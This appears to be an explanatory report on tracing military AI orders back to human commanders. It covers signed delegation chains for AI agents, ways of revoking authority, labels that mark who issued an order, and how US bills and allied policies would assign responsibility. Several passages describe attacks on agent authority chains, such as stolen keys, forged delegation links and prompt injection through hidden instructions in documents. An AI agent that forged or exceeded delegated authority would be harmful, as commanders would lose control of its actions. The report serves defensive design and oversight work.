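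A computer can easily enforce a limit of four drones, but an instruction to watch "launchers that threaten the crossing" is much harder to enforce because it requires interpretation. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to serve as the only control. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into precise rules, which the user then corrects and approves. The colonel would at least see how the software had interpreted her instructions before it acted on them.

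### Following the chain back to a person

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a credential that gains a signed block each time one agent passes part of its task to another. The first block sets the maximum authority, the expiry time and how many times agents may pass the authority on. Each later block identifies the delegating and receiving agents, states the purpose, and can only keep or narrow the powers in the block before it.

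In the river example, the chain might look like this:

- **The colonel authorises a planning agent:** four drones, the whole area, observation only, until noon on Friday, with one further delegation allowed.
- **The planning agent authorises a surveillance agent:** two of those drones, the northern half of the area, observation only, until 06:00 on Thursday.
- **The surveillance agent instructs a drone crew:** watch the farm shed until 04:00 on Thursday.

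The crew's computer would trace the instruction back to the colonel's signature. If the surveillance agent tried to use a third drone or order a strike, the check would fail. *AgentCap* (2026), a similar design, checks the signature, the limits and any revocation at every step, without relying on earlier checks.

Prakash's software checked a five-level chain in under a millisecond and rejected all 600 attacks in a security test. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, so five would take up to 1,900 bytes. A slow military radio carrying 2,400 bits per second would need about six seconds to send them. That delay is probably acceptable for a surveillance task, but it could matter for a unit that sends many orders over one link.

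Prakash rejects designs in which checking a credential requires the same secret used to sign it. If an army used such a design, any battery that could check the colonel's orders could also forge them, and so could an enemy who captured the battery's computer.

In Prakash's design, either a human or a system may sign the first block, so the chain doesn't always lead back to a person. An army that wanted to trace every order to a named officer would have to require a human signature on that block. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for American federal agencies, defines the chain as starting with a human user. It uses conventional software to sign and check credentials, because hidden instructions in a document could mislead a language model.

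Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, apply the idea to armed forces. They would place a registered officer at the start of each chain, and each delegation would narrow the authority without replacing that officer. In a swarm, each drone would have its own entry under the system that directs it, so investigators could connect a destroyed drone's actions to a commander. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design still needs testing.

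### Narrower powers and lost purposes

A record of who delegated to whom doesn't by itself limit what anyone can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that established login systems can record a chain of delegations but don't automatically reduce the authority at each step or check whether several permitted actions are dangerous in combination.

The earlier example of the unguarded supply convoy shows why that matters. If the commander's agents had permission to reassign any drone, every credential would be valid when they took one from the convoy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how each agent may shorten or reword the task it passes on, so the final action can be authenticated but "semantically detached from the original authorization". A statement of purpose in each block would help the drone crew only if the rewording preserved the commander's concern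 for the convoy.

Stolen keys are another weakness. An enemy who takes over an agent may try to link it to a commander who never authorised it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three designs for agents run by different organisations. In two of them, the recipient's signature alone can create a link between organisations, so anyone who steals the recipient's key can forge one. The third also requires the signature of the organisation that delegated the task, which could be useful when allied forces direct each other's systems.

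A commander must also be able to withdraw an agent's authority, but a unit whose radio is jammed won't learn that she has. *AgentCap*'s rule against relying on earlier checks would leave such a unit unable to confirm any order. Blycha and colleagues would instead load limits into the system before the mission, so that its authority lapses outside a certain area or after a certain time, even without contact. With a one-hour limit, the commander would lose control of a faulty agent for at most an hour, but a working one might also lose its authority if the jamming lasted longer.

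Revocation is even harder when commanders share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authority remains valid. If two commanders had authorised the same agent and one withdrew that authority, the agent could keep working for the other, but its next order would have to show whose authority remained.

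*AI Identity* (2026) found no common standard ready for use that lets every system along a chain trace the authority back to the original person. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology began its work on the subject with a draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), and the institute is still asking for comments on its project page.

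### A key is not a decision

A valid signature proves that someone or something used the colonel's key, but not that she thought about the order or even saw it. An officer going off shift might leave her card in the reader and tell her deputy the PIN so that orders can keep moving. Every order the deputy released would then carry the wrong person's authority and still pass all the battery's checks.

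An army could require a fingerprint for each order, which would make keys harder to share. Blackburn and colleagues propose a similar biometric check for actions beyond an agent's limits, such as paying someone new. But South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without a proper review. If each check took five seconds, the checks for 400 orders would take about 33 minutes of the colonel's shift and give her no new information about any target. It would make more sense to reserve the strictest checks for orders to use force.

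A second signature adds protection only if the second person examines something. The two-person rule suits a launch crew because each officer can compare the same two codes. Judging whether a shed contains a launcher is much harder, and a second officer looking at the same screen may just trust the first officer's judgment.

### Labels lost in transmission

A label can disappear as an order moves between systems. The data link to the battery may have no field for it, even though the four labels in the illustration would need only two bits. Even if the link carries the label, a battery that receives only the location, munition and time with it can't check the signature, because the signature covers the complete original message.

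Allies may also use different labels. Isode says that confidentiality labels need a table of equivalents when data moves between organisations with different security policies. Two armies using authority markings might disagree about whether an order that software proposed and an officer edited counts as "proposed" or "drafted". If the table had no equivalent for a label, the gateway would have to drop the label or hold back the order.

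When an officer reads an order over the radio, the crew can't check the original signature. They can authenticate the officer and ask for the label, but they have to take the officer's word for what it says. A missing label should mean "unknown", never "human", because otherwise a poor connection would make a machine-issued order appear to come from a person.

A strict rule against acting on unlabelled orders could also stop genuine ones. Nuclear forces face this problem too. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes how U.S. Strategic Command assesses the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything it requires. An army that tried authority markings could measure how many genuine orders they delay and how many false ones they stop.

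### Why everyone might choose the human label

Almost everyone who handles an order has a reason to mark it "written and decided by a person". The commander may not want to seem to approve whatever the software proposes, and the staff may want to avoid extra checks. A government under criticism could point to a low number of machine-issued orders. After a mistake, the same people might wish they had chosen a label that put more of the blame on the software.

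Software could assign the label automatically by checking whether it had proposed the target before the officer entered it. An officer could try to avoid the label by copying the proposal into a blank order, but the software could still match the order to the proposal. It would then sometimes mislabel an order from an officer who had found the same target independently. Reviewers could check a sample of labels against the decision records, but only after the crews had acted.

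Officers would be less tempted to retype an algorithm's proposals as their own if the labels carried no stigma. If commanders had to explain every "proposed" order but none of the "written" ones, officers would soon retype many proposals to have them labeled "written".

### How people respond to orders from machines

Recipients might obey an order marked as coming from a machine too readily because they think software is accurate, or too slowly because they doubt its right to command them. Experiments offer some support for both concerns.

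In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell people to give someone else what they believed were electric shocks, and many obeyed. Polish researchers repeated a version of the experiment with a robot giving the instructions. Science in Poland reports that two people withdrew in the group instructed by a robot and two in the group instructed by a human. That is too few refusals to detect a modest difference between the groups, but the experiment does show that people may obey a machine even when it tells them to hurt someone.

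Workplace experiments have found a little more resistance. When a supervisor told participants to impose a larger pay cut on an employee for being a single parent, people complied somewhat less if the supervisor was an AI. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found that people were also less willing to follow an AI supervisor's ethical advice than a human's. They worried less about how an AI would judge them, and they complied more when it seemed more human. A soldier might take a machine's order to hold fire less seriously than a captain's, which would be dangerous if the machine had just detected civilians.

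The evidence on advice is mixed too. In Tossell and colleagues' study, cadets followed a robot about as readily as a person. Officers in Lushenko's survey put more trust in systems that left people some control, so they might hesitate over an order marked "issued by machine". But none of these experiments tested how a trained crew responds to a lawful order with an authority marking, so they can't show how large either effect would be.

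Orders may also weaken people's sense that they are responsible for what happens. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as a commander, a person who carried out the order and a victim who received painful shocks. The researchers estimated each person's sense of control from how close together in time an action and its result seemed. It fell both in people who acted under orders and in the commanders who gave them. A signature with the colonel's name might remind her that the order is hers, though the experiment didn't test that.

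*Who is controlling whom?* suggests that having AI direct a human operator may connect a moral decision to a person better than having a human supervise AI, because the human is the one who acts. This would give the recipient of an order a larger role. It could work for a soldier at a checkpoint who can see the driver's face, but it would work badly for a rocket crew who know only a location and a time, unless the order also included enough information for them to recognise a mistake.

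An army could test the labels in an exercise by giving crews the same orders with randomly assigned labels and making some of the orders wrong. It could then measure how many wrong orders crews questioned under each label, and how much each label delayed the sound orders. Afterwards, the army would have to tell the crews that many of the labels had been false, which might make them less willing to believe real ones.

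## What do governments and armed forces require?

Most existing rules on military AI concern weapons, so they often don't cover the software that recommends what those weapons should hit. Their legal force also varies. An act of Congress binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it. A directive binds everyone in the department, but the Secretary of Defense can rewrite it. In early December 2026, the United States had a directive on autonomous weapons. There were also several bills that were more ambitious, but Congress had not enacted them, so they had no legal force.

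### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. For one weapon, appropriate judgment might mean choosing every target, and for another it might mean deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

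Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven does not fire weapons itself, so the directive probably doesn't cover it. In the river example, the directive would not have required the army to examine how the software found the shed or why the aircraft disappeared from the list.

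In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a revision to make AI systems "respect the chain of command". The revision could extend to decision-support software, or it could only require weapons to stay within a commander's limits. The narrower requirement would do little to show who chose a particular action within those limits.

Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also requires a standard way to assess the AI models that the department uses. Better assessments could show commanders how often a model is wrong, but they wouldn't show what the model contributed to a given order.

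### The 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. One of the strategy's main projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. In it, he also told officials to write contracts that let the military use AI models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects this dispute to the Senate's first attempt to regulate military AI. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that Congress was also responding to fears that autonomous systems could kill civilians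 "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

### Four bills

Members of Congress introduced several bills in June and July. Four of them deal most directly with human control:

- **The Kelly bill (S. 4682):** Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June.
- **The HALO Act (S. 4697):** Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* on 8 June.
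- **The Coons–Reed bill (S. 4707):** Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defence spending and policy, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* the same day.
- **The Beyer bill:** Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* on 17 July. Barrett is a Republican and the other two are Democrats.

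The table compares them on four points. The entries for the Coons–Reed bill describe its main section, which sets policy on autonomous weapons and AI.

| Bill | Named commander | Records | Verification | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | No | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The Pentagon's test director certifies weapons that can attack without supervision | Central repository, including near misses |
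| HALO | The highest-ranking officer with authority over the system | The same data plus the commander's identity, without that qualifier | Three senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and before fielding | Central repository and twice-yearly accounts to Congress |
| Coons–Reed | No | No requirement to record individual decisions | The Pentagon's research chief reviews systems before development and before fielding | Yearly report on how the section is working |
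| Beyer | Everyone responsible for authorising, supervising or ending the use of force | None | For five years, a commander or operator checks each target against a second source | None |

### A name on each strike

The HALO Act would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. This would prevent senior leaders from leaving all the blame with the junior officer who pressed the button. The Act defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with "operational or administrative command authority" over the system. In the river example, this might be a general who ranked far above the colonel and had never heard of the shed.

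On the first day of the war with Iran, the designated commander for more than 1,000 targets might have been the head of Central Command. The Act also requires this officer to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", which nobody could do for each target individually. He could do it for a class of engagements by setting limits in advance, as a commander does with a standing authorisation. His name on the record would then be enough to settle the authority test, but would be little help in establishing who chose a particular target.

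A planned reorganisation could make the definition even harder to apply. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. If that command had administrative authority over a drone that another general was using in combat, both the command and that general might seem to fit the definition.

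The Beyer bill's approach is more useful. It would require procedures to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force that involves AI. These procedures would identify the colonel, who authorised the strike, but might miss the analyst who ruled out the aircraft, since he only prepared the options. To include him, they would have to cover people who shape a decision as well as those who approve it.

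The Kelly bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the situation in which the system is working, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. It does not name the person responsible. The part about supervising and stopping applies only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for a weapon designed to work without a radio link, and the definition would then allow the weapon even though its design is what prevents supervision.

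The Coons–Reed bill sorts systems into two "levels of human judgment", but defines them by risk and doesn't specify what a person must do at either level. A weapon belongs in the higher level if its failure would pose a moderate to high risk to human life or safety. An AI capability belongs there if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the system's mission. The criteria for AI capabilities don't mention civilian deaths, so a program that mistakenly recommended a school as a target might fall in the lower level if the campaign could proceed without the program.

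### Records with and without a qualifier

The Kelly bill and the HALO Act have almost identical clauses on records. Both would require records of target selection data, decision logic and human operators' actions in enough detail for a review after an engagement. This would cover much of the sample record for the river crossing, including the analyst's request for weapons in range if investigators counted him as an operator. Neither clause explicitly requires a copy of the commander's screen or a record of the options that the software rejected.

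The main difference is that all six of the Kelly bill's design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Pentagon could argue that it can't store every video feed from a large drone network, or that nobody can extract intelligible decision logic from a neural network. It might be right about the second point. But the qualifier would also give it an excuse to leave out things it could easily record, such as how long an officer had a draft open.

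The HALO Act's records clause has no such qualifier, and each record would have to identify the designated commander. The Act would also require the technology and data sources behind a system to be explainable to cleared personnel, but only "to the greatest extent possible". The qualifier is sensible there because an army can always log a system's output but can't always explain it.

Another clause of the HALO Act comes close to addressing authority marking. It would require interfaces to distinguish clearly between the actions operators need to perform and those the system will perform, and to give operators timely information about the quality and sufficiency of the data behind the system's output. A screen that met the data requirement might have shown the officer who approved the Minab strike that the school's entry was years out of date. But the clause covers only the operator's screen,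 not the order the battery receives.

### Checking the system and checking the target

"Verification" has two meanings in these bills. The three Senate bills would have officials examine the system before anyone uses it. The Beyer bill would have a commander or operator check each target.

Under the Kelly bill, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who works separately from the weapons' developers, would certify weapons that can select and attack targets without supervision. Each review would include a red team that tries to jam, deceive or manipulate the system. The director would also have to confirm that the system was retested after any significant software update. The HALO Act relies on joint approval by three senior officials and would require a new review if a system's algorithms or intended targets changed materially.

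The Coons–Reed bill gives the main review to the under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before a system is fielded. This makes the review less independent, because the same office promotes new military technology. Each approval would last three years and cover substantially similar variants. Three years may be reasonable for a weapon, but a supplier might replace a language model several times in that period, and officials would have to decide whether each new version was a variant or a different system. The bill does require monitoring for changes in data and use that could make a system fail, and it gives the test director a role in checking performance under realistic conditions.

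All of these reviews would take place inside the Pentagon. The test director is the most independent of the reviewers, but the Arms Control Association reports that the department's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

None of the three Senate bills requires exercises with planted errors, which could show whether commanders notice bad recommendations. The HALO Act comes closest, providing that testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the system's suggestions. Changing "may" to "shall" would require a study of the problem found in the aircraft and drone experiments. The Kelly bill would regularly test operators on identifying targets manually, which could help them keep the skills they need to overrule software.

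The Beyer bill's target check lasts five years after enactment. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes it as a requirement to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The bill's wording is looser and requires a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". An officer could therefore rely on a report that a language model drafted and an analyst lightly edited.

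Even the stricter version might not have saved the school in Minab, because the old entry in the target database came from people and would have counted as a non-AI source. The rule would catch a target invented by a machine, but not a human mistake that appeared in both the machine's output and the database. A better rule would also require checking how old the second source was and whether it was independent of the first.

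### Reporting what went wrong

The Kelly bill proposes the most detailed incident reporting system. The Pentagon would collect failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses in one repository, modelled where practicable on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use. The repository would include cases in which AI selected a target that conflicted with the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, whether or not anyone fired. It would therefore record some successful overrides, which usually leave no trace. If the colonel had refused to strike the shed because she saw washing on the line, a record of her refusal might have helped the next commander.

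The bill would also let operators report doubts about a system or its screen without fear of reprisal. It would create a civilian-harm office under the Secretary of Defense, restoring part of the capacity that the department's inspector general found had declined.

Minab would be a borderline case for the repository. Commanders intended to hit a naval base, so a recommendation to strike a school conflicted with their intent and should be reportable. But someone could argue that the software worked properly and the database was at fault. Officials would need to classify such cases by what happened, not by which component malfunctioned.

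The HALO Act would require twice-yearly reports to Congress on significant operational uses of AI, including a detailed account of any incident that killed or injured civilians. This is close to what Amnesty International's Klasing wanted. The Beyer bill has no system for reporting incidents, but it would require one report on how often its procedures had delayed or prevented the use of force. That report would at least give both sides some evidence about whether human checks are too slow for war.

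### Is Maven covered?

What the bills would require of Maven depends on phrases they leave unclear. The Kelly bill applies to any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" but doesn't define the second term. Maven would probably count as one. But only autonomous weapons would need certification by the test director, so the bill would require record-keeping for Maven but not certification.

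The HALO Act covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets or courses of action. Since Maven can send a fire order straight to the artillery, a lawyer could argue that the software and the guns form one weapon system. Another could point to the Act's exemption for systems that are not weapons. The Act also exempts systems whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. A program that reduced 3,000 objects to 40 might qualify, and the records clause would then not cover its part in the decision.

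The reports to Congress have a much wider scope, because they cover any AI the department uses. The HALO Act might therefore require the Pentagon to tell Congress about a deadly mistake involving Maven even if it didn't require the Pentagon to keep the records that would explain the mistake.

The Coons–Reed bill also applies to AI capabilities in general, but its exceptions include "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Its coverage of Maven might depend on whether Maven counts as semi-autonomous or as an ordinary analytical tool. The Beyer bill is probably the broadest, because it applies to any use of force "involving" an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" and doesn't limit the second term to weapons. It would seem to cover a strike planned in Maven.

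All four bills make some allowance for defensive systems, but they differ in which systems they exempt and from which rules. The Beyer bill exempts missile defence altogether. The HALO Act exempts certain defences that must act too quickly for individual approvals, provided that death or serious injury isn't a foreseeable result. A battery with friendly aircraft nearby, like the Patriots in 2003, might not meet that condition.

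### What survived in the defence bill

Congress usually legislates on such matters through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text mostly follows the Coons–Reed bill and adds substantial parts of the Kelly bill. The Republican majority accepted the combined framework.

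The text keeps the Coons–Reed policy that the Pentagon should "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It also adopts the Kelly bill's "ultimate human responsibility", its design requirements for supervision and intervention, and its incident repository. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

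The framework described by the Arms Control Association includes records of target selection data and logic. The association's summary doesn't mention the operники' actions covered by the Kelly bill's records clause, or the designated commander in the HALO Act. If negotiators kept the records of the machine's logic but dropped those of human actions, investigators could reconstruct the machine's recommendation without learning what anyone did with it.

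The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also includes sections on security standards for AI agents and on "derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". If each output had to state its source, a commander could more easily notice when two reports came from the same detection. To help in a case like Minab, each output would also need to give the date of the original information.

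In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomes the Senate text's reviews and incident repository as important steps. But the Arms Control Association stresses that the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Both descriptions fit, since the text would allow more use of AI while improving the records of that use.

The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). MeriTalk reports that this version would create a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to operation. The programme isn't confined to weapons, so it should cover Maven. The House version also orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star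 Command for Autonomous Systems*. Incident reporting probably has a better chance of surviving negotiations than a rule found in only one chamber's text, because both texts contain some form of it.

In July, the Senate voted against opening debate on its bill. The motion needed 60 votes and received 50, with 46 against. Senate Democrats opposed it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the military action against Iran and the overall level of spending. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing a joint text among Congress's unfinished tasks.

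The bill was still pending in early December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse along with the four separate bills. Democrats will then control both chambers, which might improve the stricter proposals' chances, though the president could still veto them.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and a defined means of human control throughout their lives. It also opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2024 the ministry added *JSP 936*, a directive that sets out how its staff must apply these principles and requires parts of the department to appoint senior officers responsible for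 AI.

These are internal rules, so the ministry can change them without Parliament's approval. The appointed officers answer for how their organisations adopt and manage AI. A gun crew that knew their names still wouldn't know who decided on a particular strike, but an investigator would know whom to ask about the choice of software or its settings.

NATO members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One calls for clear human responsibility, and another for AI that people can understand and trace. They apply to military AI generally, including decision-support systems such as the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. The principles are political commitments, and each ally decides how to carry them out. Two armies could both claim to follow the traceability principle even if one kept a record of every rejected option and the other kept only the final order.

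Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group has until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The group's working description covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks, so it would not cover an order that a colonel approves after 56 seconds.

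The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, in December 2024. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and calls for governments' views on the risks and opportunities. It isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how much a person must know before approving a machine's proposal.

### China and the understanding with Washington

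China has long supported human control in general terms, but its definition of the weapons it would ban is very narrow. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they met all five of these conditions: they were lethal, worked without any human intervention, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and could learn to exceed human expectations. The ban would not cover almost any system that a person could switch off, or any software that only makes recommendations.

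In March 2026, China's Defence Ministry criticised American military uses of AI and warned against giving algorithms power over life and death. Its statement covers what other armies should avoid but not what a Chinese commander must check before approving a recommendation.

In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the affirmation. Two years later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

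If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" could describe a commander who spends an hour comparing options, an officer who gives each name 20 seconds or an engineer who sets a threshold months earlier. Without a written text, neither government can show that the other has broken its word. Even with one, compliance would be hard to verify, because each side would have to reveal how its headquarters make decisions.

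### Rules that would help

The next table sets out what each rule would contribute to telling a commander's orders from an algorithm's.

| Rule | Status | Covers decision support? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Probably not | That a weapon's design allows human judgment |
| Senate defence text | Proposed | Unclear | How a system selected a target, and some incidents |
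| House defence text | Proposed | Yes | AI incidents across the department |
| HALO Act | Proposed | Partly | What the system and its operators did, and which senior commander answers for it |
| Beyer bill | Proposed | Probably | Who authorised and supervised a strike |
| British policy | Binding within the ministry | Yes | Who is responsible for a system |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | Little, unless allies turn them into detailed rules |
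| UN resolution | Not binding | Yes | Nothing about a particular order |
| US–China understanding | Reported orally | Apparently | Nothing that an outsider could check |

The most useful law would combine the HALO Act's record-keeping requirements with the Beyer bill's wider scope and list of responsible people. For the strike on the shed, an investigator would then have records of the software's proposal and the operators' actions, along with the colonel's name, and the army couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that the software wasn't a weapon. Lawmakers would still need to require records of the rejected options and of what the commander's screen showed, because without them nobody could tell whether she had a real choice.

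Requiring a human in the loop would help much less. The colonel was in the loop, and so, by their own account, were the Israeli officers who added only a stamp of approval. An army can satisfy such a rule whether the order is the commander's or the algorithm's. None of the four bills would require the order itself to carry a label, so the crew would have to act before anyone consulted the records.
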